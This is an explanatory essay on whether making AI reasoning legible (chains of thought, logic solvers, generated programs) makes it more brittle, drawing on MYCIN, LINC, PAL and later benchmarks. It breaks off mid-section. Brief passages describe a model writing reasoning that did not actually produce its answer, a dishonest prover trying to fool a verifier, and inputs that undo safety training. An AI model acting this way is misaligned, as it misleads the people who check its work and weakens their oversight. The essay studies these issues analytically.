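# Does making AI reasoning more legible make it more brittle?

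## What legible and brittle mean, and why they might conflict

Some AI systems write out their reasoning in steps that somebody else can read, such as sentences, logical formulas or lines of a program. Others compute an answer with a neural network, a set of connected arithmetic units whose connection strengths are learned from examples, and show no steps. Reasoning is *legible* when a person or a weaker model can follow it well enough to notice errors in it. Since the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers have suspected that systems which reason in explicit symbols are more *brittle*, meaning that they fail abruptly where other systems would get only slightly worse. But people use "brittle" for several different problems, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

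### One problem, three solutions

A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 16 pupils. How many pencils are left?

One network outputs "4" and nothing else. A language model that writes a *chain of thought*, meaning the text of intermediate steps before its answer, might produce this: seven boxes hold 84 pencils, the pupils take 80, so 4 remain. A third system writes a short program and lets an interpreter run it:

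```
bought = 7 * 12
given = 16 * 5
print(bought - given)
```

All three are right. They differ in what they leave behind for someone who doubts the answer.

The bare "4" gives a reader nothing to check, so anyone who doubts it has to solve the problem again. It came from *soft computation*, meaning computation on continuous numbers inside a neural network, with no discrete intermediate symbols. Smolensky (1988), a cognitive scientist who argued for neural networks as models of the mind, contrasted this with symbolic programs. In a symbolic program, a rule's condition either holds or fails and its conclusion is either available or not, whereas in a network these are matters of degree. A chain of thought mixes the two, since the network computes each word softly but the words are discrete and anyone can read them.

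"Well enough to notice errors" is hard to measure as it stands. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, replaced it with something testable, which they call *checkability*. A prover writes solutions and a verifier accepts or rejects them. Two conditions have to hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
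- **Soundness:** if any prover of the same model class writes an incorrect solution, the verifier rejects it, even when that prover is trying to fool it.

Soundness is the more demanding condition. A dishonest solution to the pencil problem might say "sixteen pupils at five each take 75 pencils, so 9 remain", and a verifier that accepts this is unsound however many honest solutions it also accepts. No real network meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that often accepts correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones that limited optimisation can find. They also concede that checkability may miss part of what people want from legibility.

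*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instead measures how weaker models' accuracy changes as they read longer and longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning. This tests whether a weaker model can use the reasoning, but a model may benefit from reasoning without being able to catch the mistakes in it.

Of the three solutions, the program has the arithmetic that is easiest to check. But the interpreter would also run `7 * 10` without an error. It guarantees only that the program's instructions are carried out correctly, so someone still has to check that they match the problem about the school's pencils.

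Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it is what led the model to its answer. A language model could settle on 4 in its internal layers and write the sentences about boxes and pupils afterwards. Those sentences would be legible and checkable but unfaithful. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from faithfulness because a reader can verify a solution without considering how the prover arrived at it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides evidence of this gap. It measures how much each step of a chain of thought matters to the outcome, then tests how well the text alone reveals which steps matter. The text reveals them reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones.

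### Four complaints in one word

The pencil problem also serves to pull apart the uses of "brittle".

*Sensitivity to small changes.* Adding the sentence "Three of the boxes are blue" leaves the answer at 4, so a system that now subtracts 3 has failed in this sense. Researchers can measure this sensitivity by rewording every test item without changing the right answer, then recording how far accuracy falls or how often the output changes.

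One form of brittleness is outright failure. When reasoning is written as a program, one misspelled variable makes the interpreter print an error message and no answer, while a slip of the same size in a chain of thought may do no harm. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared early expert systems to a high plateau of competence that ends in a precipice. They wrote that people fall too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because layers of more general knowledge cushion the fall. Measuring this brittleness requires plotting accuracy against difficulty or distance from familiar cases, since an average would hide a sudden drop. It also requires a separate count of runs that return no answer.

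Brittleness can mean *failure under distribution shift*, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained or designed on. For example, a network trained only on two-digit numbers might be given eight-digit ones. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used the word in this sense in *CYC*, describing software as brittle when faced with problems its builders had not foreseen. The measure is the gap between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on inputs from elsewhere.

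*Lower average accuracy.* Sometimes "brittle" means only that the explicit method gets fewer ordinary problems right. This is a serious drawback, but it is a *legibility tax* rather than brittleness. The legibility tax is the accuracy a system gives up to be legible, compared with a system optimised for correctness alone. Researchers can measure it by giving both systems the same test. Kirchner and colleagues found such a tax on grade-school mathematics.

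A more legible system can be less accurate on a test without being more brittle. Suppose system A scores 90 per cent on a test and 60 per cent on a harmlessly reworded version, while system B, which is more legible, scores 80 and 78. A is more brittle, so B is the better choice for anyone who expects reworded problems. Researchers also disagree about whether legibility generally reduces accuracy. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic explanation methods by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reports that the field's move to neural networks often traded interpretability for accuracy, and that some researchers regard the trade-off as a myth.

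### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The criticism that legible systems are brittle goes back to expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. The classic example is MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first considered a large network of linked facts, then turned to if-then rules, partly because the rules were legible enough for its medical experts to follow and criticise the reasoning they produced when chained.

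MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. Under one of them, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that an organism is bacteroides if it is gram-negative in a stain test, rod-shaped and anaerobic. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures strength of belief. When a rule has several conditions, the program takes the smallest of their certainty factors and weakens the conclusion accordingly.

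The rules chain backwards from a goal. Suppose the goal is to find which organisms require therapy. Under RULE090, an organism requires therapy if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is associated with significant disease. Significant disease therefore becomes a subgoal. RULE032 gives strong evidence for it (0.9) if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant. Contamination is the next subgoal. RULE039 gives weak evidence about this (0.4) if the culture is of blood, the organism is gram-positive, and the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. When the rules cannot deduce a fact, such as whether penicillinase was added, the program prompts the physician for it. If the physician types WHY, the program displays RULE039 in English. Typing WHY again displays RULE032, and a third time displays RULE090.

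This explanation is faithful as well as legible. Each rule is executable code that the program can also translate into English, so the physician reads the same rules the program runs.

MYCIN's readable rules did not obviously make its advice worse within its specialty. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (first published in 1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty and several less senior prescribers. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65 per cent of ratings, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty members and 62.5 per cent for the best of them. Ten cases are a small sample, however. MYCIN also coped with missing data, because it skipped any rule whose facts the physician could not supply.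 In one case a skin sign pointed to meningococcal meningitis, and Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have treated for that disease without the sign, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign of having reached their limits. He illustrates the second problem with a patient who has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The medical expert system MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, McCarthy writes, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. In a later section, *Common Sense Knowledge*, he explains that intestinal damage causes a loss of fluid that is likely to be fatal while the antibiotic is still working. MYCIN does not predict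 what happens to a patient during treatment. Its variables cover bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death.

Legibility offers limited help here because the fault is an omission. A physician who reads the trace can spot a wrong rule, but every rule in this trace may be sound, and only a reader who already knows that cholera patients need fluids will notice what is missing. McCarthy expected the physician to know this. In the discussion at the end of the lecture's last part, *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said it was not clear that MYCIN itself needed common sense.

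McCarthy also notes that MYCIN outputs "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium discovered after the program was completed. This kind of outright failure is much safer, because the user knows at once that the program can't help.

It is unclear how much of this brittleness comes from using explicit rules at all. McCarthy compared MYCIN with what a sensible person knows, not with a neural network. Some of the strongest critics of brittleness wanted more explicit knowledge. Lenat and colleagues blamed brittleness on rules that were too few and too narrow, and they started CYC to fix it by writing down an enormous stock of common sense. McCarthy went a little further and doubted that production rules, the kind MYCIN uses, could adequately represent common-sense facts, since each such rule ties a fact to one particular procedure.

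Smolensky gives the better argument for a real conflict. A symbolic system is discrete by default, and someone has to build extra machinery by hand to soften it. MYCIN's certainty factors are such machinery, but they soften only the certainty attached to a conclusion and don't help with a bacterium missing from the program's vocabulary. A network that retrieves rules by resemblance would find the best match to a new situation even when no match is very good, which is a reason to expect soft systems to degrade more gently. This argument rests on how the systems are designed, though, and the same property means that a soft system can return an answer when "unrecognized response" would have been the right output.

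### Soft computation breaks too

Neural networks are notoriously vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because a continuous function can be very steep.

For example, suppose a single unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.1, and an attacker changes every input by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.1. If the attacker matches each sign to its weight, the changes all add up and the sum moves by 10. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

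Kirchner and colleagues recount that a decade of work on defending image-recognition networks had limited success. Language models take in discrete words or word fragments, so attacks on them are less straightforward to compute, but attackers keep finding inputs that undo a model's safety training, with or without access to its internals. A verifier that is itself a neural network is also vulnerable. Its computation is soft rather than exact, so its soundness is established only against the attacks somebody has tried.

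Adversarial examples are worst cases that someone searched for, whereas McCarthy's cholera patient is a case any hospital could see. They measure different things, and neither shows that one approach is more brittle than the other. Showing that would require testing both kinds of system on the same changed inputs.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Explicit steps are also a concern when the inputs don't change, because errors can accumulate. Suppose a chain has $n$ steps, each step fails independently with probability $p$, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The chain succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, that is about 0.61, so a chain whose steps are each 99 per cent reliable fails on roughly two problems in five.

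If we add a checker that catches 90 per cent of the wrong steps, and the system repairs each one it catches, then each step has a 0.001 probability of being wrong and staying wrong. The chain succeeds with probability $0.999^{50}$, about 0.95.

These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. Real errors cluster, because one misreading of the problem can corrupt ten steps, and a checker that misreads the problem in the same way will pass all ten. Some errors are harmless, and later steps correct others, so 0.61 is too low. The calculation also assumes that false alarms do no damage and that repairs always work. If only half of the repairs work, 0.95 drops to about 0.76.

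The repair needs steps that something can check. A network that outputs only "4" may go through long internal computations, and noise can build up in continuous vectors too, but nobody outside can identify the step that went wrong. They can only check the final answer, where that is possible, and start again if the check rejects it. On a short chain, this works nearly as well as checking each step. With the same 90 per cent checker and unlimited restarts, it gets the 50-step problem right about 94 per cent of the time. At 500 steps, checking each step gives the right answer about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for checking only the answer.

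The calculation leaves out the risk of misreading the problem when putting it into checkable form. Suppose this happens with probability $q$, and the checker cannot detect it because every later step follows correctly from the wrong starting point. The 50-step chain then succeeds with probability $(1-q) \times 0.95$. Once $q$ reaches about 0.36, the checked chain does no better than the unchecked one.

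## Translating language into formal logic

In 2023 several research groups used the language model only to translate a problem into logic, and left the deduction to a *solver*, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules. A solver applies those rules correctly at every step, so deductive errors no longer accumulate along the chain. The risk of misreading the problem, $q$ in the calculation above, remains, and now lies entirely in the translation, or *formalisation*.

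*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) examines the benefits and drawbacks of translating language into formal logic. In this system, a language model writes each premise and the proposed conclusion in first-order logic, a formal language for stating which objects have which properties and relations. Prover9, an established theorem prover, then returns True if the conclusion follows from the premises, False if its negation follows, and Uncertain if neither does. If a formula breaks the rules of the notation, Prover9 returns an error. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, repeated attempts give different translations. LINC makes ten, discards those that produce errors, and takes a majority vote on the remaining results.

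The prover's derivation produces the answer, so it faithfully shows how the answer was reached, as MYCIN's rules did, and anyone can check it. Checking it doesn't establish whether the formulas match the English.

### Harry reads *Walden*

One problem that LINC failed to solve with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, has four premises: books contain knowledge, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and Harry read Thoreau's book *Walden*. The task is to judge whether Harry is smarter than before, and any human reader would answer True.

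GPT-4 wrote the fact about Harry as

$$\text{Reads}(\text{Harry}, \text{Walden})$$

Here "Reads" is a *predicate*, a symbol for a property or relation, and the brackets hold the things it applies to. The rule about becoming smarter came out as

$$\forall x\,(\text{Gains}(x, \text{Knowledge}) \rightarrow \text{Smarter}(x))$$

The sign $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", and the arrow means "if … then". With $\wedge$ for "and", the rule about reading was

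$$\forall x\,\forall y\,(\text{Person}(x) \wedge \text{Reads}(x,y) \wedge \text{Book}(y) \rightarrow \text{Gains}(x, \text{Knowledge}))$$

The formula for the remaining premise, that books contain knowledge, plays no part in the proof.

To prove Smarter(Harry), Prover9 has to establish Gains(Harry, Knowledge). The reading rule supplies that only if Person(Harry), Reads(Harry, Walden) and Book(Walden) all hold, and the formulas contain only Reads(Harry, Walden). The original English leaves out that Harry is a person because English speakers take that for granted. The premise does call *Walden* a book, but GPT-4 dropped that detail in translation. Prover9 can't prove the opposite conclusion either, so the output is Uncertain. With the two missing facts added, the proof takes two steps.

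This is a failure of omission, like MYCIN's advice on the cholera patient, but it is much easier to spot because seeing what is missing requires no medical training.

The choice of symbols can also lose information. Another problem describes Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician and asks whether he was German. In the version that Olausson and colleagues print in their main text, the translation is

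$$\text{NaziGermanPolitician}(\text{HeinrichSchmidt})$$

Prover9 treats that whole symbol as one arbitrary label, no different from "P17", even though a person can read the word "German" in it. The conclusion uses a separate label, German, and no rule connects the two, so the output is again Uncertain. The readable name may even do some harm, because a human checker can supply the missing connection without noticing.

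In a survey of such translation, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) show that even a careful translator can get every sentence right on its own and still choose symbols that block the proof. For example, "Every student passed some exam" can be translated using a relation between students and exams or a single predicate, PassedSomeExam. Both translations are correct, but only the relation can be combined with a later premise about which exam somebody passed.

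### Long proofs and ordinary sentences

Olausson and colleagues tested LINC with GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. They used 360 problems from ProofWriter, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems in English, with proofs of up to five steps. With LINC, GPT-4 got 98.3 per cent right and GPT-3.5 got 96.4 per cent. StarCoder+ with LINC beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by ten percentage points. With chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the proofs grew longer, and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on proofs of more than one step. With LINC, both models stayed at or near perfect accuracy at every proof length.

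The worked examples in the prompts came from a different collection, FOLIO, whose problems average 5.3 premises, while ProofWriter's average 18.8. A model reasoning in prose therefore has to find the relevant premises among many more than its examples contained, whereas LINC translates every sentence and leaves the selection to Prover9. LINC, the more legible method, was less brittle under this distribution shift. However, ProofWriter's sentences are short and formulaic, which makes them among the easiest English to translate.

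In a control condition, the model wrote out the logic and then gave the answer itself, without Prover9. This did not appear to be more accurate than answering directly. The gain came from Prover9's exact deduction, so a model that interprets its own formulas loosely doesn't get it.

FOLIO is harder to translate because experts wrote its problems in more natural English. Olausson and colleagues discarded 22 faulty problems and tested on the remaining 182. LINC raised StarCoder+ from 41.8 per cent with chain of thought to 56.0, and GPT-3.5 from 54.9 to 62.6. GPT-4 scored lower with LINC (72.5 per cent) than with chain of thought (75.3). The p-value for that difference was 0.58, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The test therefore shows no clear loss of accuracy from legibility, though 182 problems are too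 few to rule out a loss of several points.

The two methods had similar totals but made very different mistakes. Of the 74 problems that at least one method got wrong, both got only 21 wrong, and 16 of those were ambiguous or wrongly specified. Chain of thought failed at the deduction. In one problem, the premises were that students with an F1 visa must apply for one of two work permits, and that Mike must apply for one of them. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. This reverses the rule, which is an error Prover9 cannot make.

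### Why LINC answered less often

On FOLIO with GPT-4, LINC had higher precision than chain of thought (93 per cent against 81) but lower recall (60 per cent against 75). *Precision* here is the share of a method's True and False answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of problems whose correct answer is True or False that the method gets right.

For every 100 problems, LINC answered True or False on 41 and was right on about 38. Chain of thought answered True or False on 59 and was right on about 48. LINC therefore gave about 3 wrong answers, compared with about 11 for chain of thought, but also gave about 10 fewer correct ones.

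Most of this happens because removing a premise in first-order logic never makes a new conclusion provable. Harry's problem lost two facts, which changed the answer from True to Uncertain, but losing facts could not have changed it to False. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's translations often dropped information but rarely added any, so most of the damage was of this kind. The exception is dropping a condition from a rule. If GPT-4 had dropped Person(x) from the reading rule, the rule would have covered parrots and scanners too, and Prover9 could have proved falsehoods from it.

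A wrong answer of Uncertain is fairly safe for somebody who acts only on True and False. But it is a worse signal than MYCIN's "unrecognized response", because Uncertain is also the correct answer to many FOLIO problems. The user can't tell from the output whether the premises leave the question open or the translation lost something.

### Formulas that won't run and formulas that mean the wrong thing

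Harry's formulas are grammatical, so Prover9 can process them. Syntax errors prevented it from processing 13 per cent of GPT-4's translations, 24 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 38 per cent of StarCoder+'s. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways. In one problem, "Summer" is a property of a year in one formula and a thing that students love in another. A human reader would have little trouble with this, but Prover9 rejects the whole set.

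Voting works well against such errors because a problem still gets an answer as long as some of the ten attempts run, but it can't correct an omission that all ten share.

Later work therefore reports two numbers. The *execution rate* is the share of problems for which the system produces formulas that run, and *execution accuracy* is the share of those problems that it answers correctly. If a failure to run counts as a wrong answer, overall accuracy is the product of the two.

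The distinction matters because the usual remedy works on only one of the two kinds of failure. Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues built in the same year as LINC, sends the solver's error message back to the language model and asks for a corrected version. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports its results with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Logic-LM produced running programs for 32.6 per cent of the questions and got 60.0 per cent of those right, so its overall accuracy was 19.6 per cent. Plain chain of thought reached 35.1 per cent. The more legible method was therefore 15.5 points less accurate, on puzzles that seem ideal for a solver.

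Ni and colleagues also varied the number of repair rounds, using the later model GPT-4o and a single attempt per question. Two rounds raised the execution rate from 87.8 to 97.4 per cent and accuracy from 36.1 to 45.7. With a third round, the execution rate rose to 97.8, but accuracy fell back to 36.5. Some of that change is probably noise. Still, error messages show what the solver can't parse, and a model can fix a parsing error by writing something simpler that is wrong.

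The choice of formal language also affects accuracy. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate the same problems into four formal languages. Averaged over models and prompt styles, overall accuracy was 65.3 per cent with ordinary first-order notation and 45.8 per cent with the rule language Pyke. The differences were far larger for individual models. Llama-8B, a small model, averaged 54.9 per cent in one notation for first-order logic and 6.8 per cent in answer set programming, a language with two kinds of negation that models tend to mix up. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three solvers that showed the same pattern. These systems are brittle in the sense that a seemingly technical change of notation can determine whether they work on the same problem.

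Recent models, at least the large ones, make far fewer syntax errors when writing formulas. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on a simpler logic with no "for every". On one set of puzzles, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made practically no syntax errors and Google's gemma4-31b made them in 0.1 per cent of cases. On the paper's own, more varied benchmark, their error rates were 7.8 and 3.9 per cent, and the smaller qwen3-8b's was 30.6 per cent.

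Models have improved less evenly at preserving meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues scored each formula by how well the solutions it allows match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 on the puzzles, 0.79 on the varied benchmark and 0.32 on a set of combinatorial problems. Its syntax error rate on the combinatorial problems was 18 per cent, which can explain only a fraction of the shortfall there. The errors also followed the same pattern as LINC's. Formulas more often allowed wrong solutions than excluded correct ones, as one would expect if the translator left out constraints.

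When the team compared output formats on the varied benchmark, models made the fewest syntax errors in DIMACS, a bare format in which numbers stand for the variables. They made more in CPMpy, a Python library for writing constraints whose notation people find easier to read. But their CPMpy formulas more often expressed what the problem meant, scoring 0.58 for meaning against 0.36 for DIMACS.

Models may get the meaning wrong partly because they have to choose the symbols themselves. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, removed that task by giving models a list of predicates with their meanings. A solver then checked whether each translated sentence was logically equivalent to a reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini passed this check on 94 per cent of sentences from a logic course and 80 per cent of FOLIO premises. The FOLIO figure is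 probably too low, because the reference formula was wrong for 93 of 302 premises that two OpenAI models consistently failed.

Current models translate single sentences well when given a fixed vocabulary. But if each sentence independently has a 94 per cent chance of being translated correctly, all five premises of a five-premise argument will be correct only about 73 per cent of the time. A fixed vocabulary also would not have solved the problem in the Harry example, because none of the sentences said that Harry was a person.

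### Using the solver to catch mistranslations

A solver cannot check a formula against the English sentence it translates, but it can sometimes show that the formula must be wrong. Draft-and-Prune relies on law school admission questions having exactly one correct option. The language model first drafts a plan in English that lists the entities, the variables and how to turn each sentence into a constraint. From the plan it writes a program for the solver Z3, which tests every answer option against the constraints. If no option passes, the program contradicts itself. If several pass, a constraint is probably missing or too weak. The system discards the program in both cases and chooses the most common answer among the programs that leave a single option.

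With twenty attempts per question, this pruning raised GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.1 to 78.4 per cent. Without pruning, going from ten attempts to twenty added less than a percentage point, because the vote still included answers from faulty programs. With GPT-4o, the method used about 125,000 tokens, or word fragments, per question. Twenty chain-of-thought attempts used about 40,000 but reached only 38 per cent accuracy.

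The check depends on the format of the exam. In FOLIO, "Uncertain" is a valid answer, so a missing fact produces no comparable sign of error. A program can also pass the check and still be wrong. Ni and colleagues examined 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong. In 19 of them, every program had failed the check, so the system could have declined to answer. In the other 32, programs that gave a single but wrong option had passed, and either no correct program passed or the wrong ones outvoted the correct ones. The 2026 survey by Brunello and colleagues treats syntax checking as reliable and checking meaning as an open problem.

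### Solvers and stronger models

Whether a solver improves accuracy depends first on the problem. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared solver pipelines with chain of thought, using GPT-4o. On zebra puzzles, where the reader works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, the best solver pipeline got 71.7 per cent right and chain of thought got 28.2. These puzzles state every rule outright and require a long search with much backtracking. On EntailmentBank, whose science questions leave many of the rules unstated, the solver pipeline got 27.4 per cent and chain of thought got 81.8. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the EntailmentBank pipeline had no worked example in its prompt, and on zebra puzzles one example roughly doubled the accuracy of the same setup. The direction of the result still fits Harry's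 case, because a prover can use only the facts and rules that somebody has written down.

How much a solver helps also depends on the model, and the results have changed since LINC. On ProntoQA, another collection of computer-generated reasoning problems, Beiser and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.8 per cent with chain of thought alone, which leaves a solver almost no room to improve. AR-LSAT left more room. Ni and colleagues found that Draft-and-Prune raised GLM-4-plus from 49.1 per cent with chain of thought to 80.0, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, from 83.0 to 93.8. The advantage disappeared with Kimi-K2.5, a stronger model from 2026, which scored 95.7 per cent with chain of thought and 95.4 with the solver pipeline.

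The solver pipeline sampled ten formalisations per question in these tests, which gave it an unfair advantage if chain of thought had only one attempt. When Ni and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the solver pipeline still did clearly better. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

AR-LSAT can no longer settle the question. Ni and colleagues found wrong labels on eight of its 230 questions, and a ninth question that doesn't belong to its puzzle. A flawless system would therefore score about 96 per cent on the original labels, and Kimi-K2.5 scores close to that with or without a solver. On a benchmark like this, making the reasoning more legible has almost no effect on accuracy.

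The solver can still give such a model a derivation that others can check. The derivation is useful only if the formulas are right, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that they are. On a yes-or-no puzzle, a formula that misstates the clues can still lead to the right answer by luck. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a model to use solvers on such puzzles and rewarded a formula equivalent to the reference as much as a correct answer. They tested equivalence by having a solver search for any case in which one formula holds and the other doesn't. This test needs a reference formula, which generated puzzles include. A user's own question doesn't come with one, so somebody still has to check the formulas against the English.

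## Writing programs instead of prose

Language models are trained on far more Python than first-order logic, and programs can be used for counting and calculation in addition to deduction. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) therefore had a language model write a Python program for each question and used the interpreter to do the calculation.

The prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by a program but no answer. Variable names such as `bagel_cost` show what each number stands for. The model writes a program in the same style for the new question, and the interpreter runs it once to produce the system's answer. Program of Thoughts, which another group released shortly afterwards, applies the same idea to mathematics. The program faithfully shows how the system calculated its answer, but not why the model wrote those lines.

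### Pete's contact lenses

One test question is about Pete, who wears single-use contact lenses. A box holds 90 lenses and costs $100, with 10 per cent off. If Pete buys two boxes, how much does each pair cost? Two boxes cost $180 and hold 90 pairs, so each pair costs $2.

Gao and colleagues also had Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, reason in prose about a version in which a box costs $5,451,440. Codex correctly worked out a discounted price of $4,906,296 per box and counted 180 lenses in two boxes. Then it wrote that 4,906,296 divided by 180 is 2,725,849, which is about a hundred times the true quotient of 27,257.20.

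A program that follows the same steps avoids the slip:

```
box_price = 5451440 * 0.9
lenses = 2 * 90
answer = box_price / lenses
```

It returns 27257.2, which is still wrong. The last line divides the price of one box by the number of lenses in two boxes, and it gives the cost of a single lens when the question asks about a pair. Each mistake halves the result, and the right answer is $109,028.80. As in the pencil problem, Python runs the wrong formula without raising an error, but a person who reads the last line has a fair chance of noticing that it is wrong.

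### Larger numbers

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. Codex solved 72.0 per cent of them by writing programs and 65.6 per cent by chain of thought. Gao and colleagues then built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, Codex still solved 61.2 per cent with programs, but only 23.1 per cent with chain of thought.

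Making the numbers in a problem larger usually leaves the method of solution unchanged, so it tests sensitivity to small changes. Chain of thought lost about 65 per cent of its accuracy, while programs lost 15 per cent. Writing programs, the more legible and exact method, was much less brittle. Putting large numbers into the prompt's examples raised chain of thought's accuracy only from 23.3 to 23.8 per cent.

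Gao and colleagues compared the prose solutions to 25 questions in both versions to find out whether the large numbers had disrupted the model's reasoning or only caused arithmetic errors. They judged the reasoning nearly identical in 16. That count seems slightly high, since it includes the question about Pete's lenses, where Codex ignored the discount in the original version but applied it in the harder one.

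The test's answer key also favours programs somewhat. Most of the answers come from PAL itself, because Gao and colleagues reran programs that had solved the original questions, this time with the larger numbers. If a program had reached the original answer by luck, its error would enter the key, and PAL could score a point by repeating it. The researchers checked 25 programs and found no such error. A few per cent of the key could still be wrong, but that would not explain a gap of 38 points.

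Some of the new questions are absurd. In one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the task is to find the number of yellow cars. The arithmetic gives minus 46,593,607, which a program prints as it would any other number. GSM-Hard gives credit for correct calculation but not for noticing that a question makes no sense.

### Notation or execution?

A program differs from prose in its notation and in having an interpreter to run it. Gao and colleagues changed one part at a time to test which mattered on GSM8K. When each solution in the prompt's examples was a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, accuracy fell from 72.0 to 47.8 per cent. The interpreter runs short and long programs equally well, so the loss must come from the model, which apparently needs the intermediate lines to work out what to calculate.

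Replacing the meaningful variable names with single letters reduced accuracy from 71.8 to 59.0 per cent, below the 63.1 per cent for chain of thought in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0 per cent. The interpreter ignores names and comments, but in this case these features, which make a program readable for people, also made the model more accurate.

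In another variant, the model wrote the full program and then had to predict its output without running it. Accuracy fell to 23.2 per cent, only slightly above the 19.7 per cent for answering with no steps. Code without an interpreter therefore scored far below prose, but the comparison is unfair because a chain of thought includes the intermediate results, whereas this variant required the final number immediately after the program.

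*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the missing condition with a similar model. The model solved 22 per cent of GSM8K problems when it predicted the output directly, and 45 per cent when it wrote down the value of each variable as the program progressed. It solved 63 per cent with chain of thought in prose, and 71 per cent when Python ran the program. The lack of intermediate results therefore explains much of the collapse, though chain of thought still did better than simulating the code.

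That difference has disappeared in newer models. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and route planning. The models solved 17.2 per cent in prose and 17.4 per cent when they wrote a program and simulated it step by step. Running the same programs in Python raised this to 48.8 per cent. The gain came from exact execution, as it did for LINC, and almost none of it came from writing in code. The advantage of running the programs grew as problems got harder, because accuracy in prose and simulation fell faster.

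However, the overall scores are suspiciously low. No method solved any of the 68 problems in a group that includes ordinary sorting and scheduling, which Python handles easily. Unclear instructions or overly strict scoring may be the cause. Either would affect all three conditions, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores.

A model that simulates a faulty program can sometimes work around a mistake that would stop Python. Tong and colleagues found that this rarely helped. Simulation succeeded where Python failed on 1.6 per cent of attempts, while the reverse happened on 33.1 per cent. About 70 per cent of Python's failures were wrong answers from programs that ran to the end, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Most failures therefore gave the user no warning, as with the program for Pete's lenses.

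The model also has to be good at programming. Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model with weak coding skills, scored 8.6 per cent when writing programs and 26.5 per cent when using chain of thought. The later text-davinci-003 scored 69.8 per cent with programs and 65.3 per cent with chain of thought.

### Counting sarcastic remarks

Suppose the question is how many remarks in a text are sarcastic. Python can count them, but nobody knows how to write exact rules that reliably identify sarcasm. PAL would need either such rules or a model that judges every remark while writing the program.

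Chain of Code lets the model call a function that doesn't exist. Python tries each line in turn, and when a line fails, the language model predicts its effect. To do this, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the *program state*, meaning the current values of all variables. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

| Line | What runs it | State afterwards |
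|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | answer = 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")` | Python fails, so the language model takes over | answer = 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | answer = 2 |

Python can't run the second line because there is no function called `is_sarcastic`. The model judges the remark sarcastic and writes the new state, which Python uses to run the third line.

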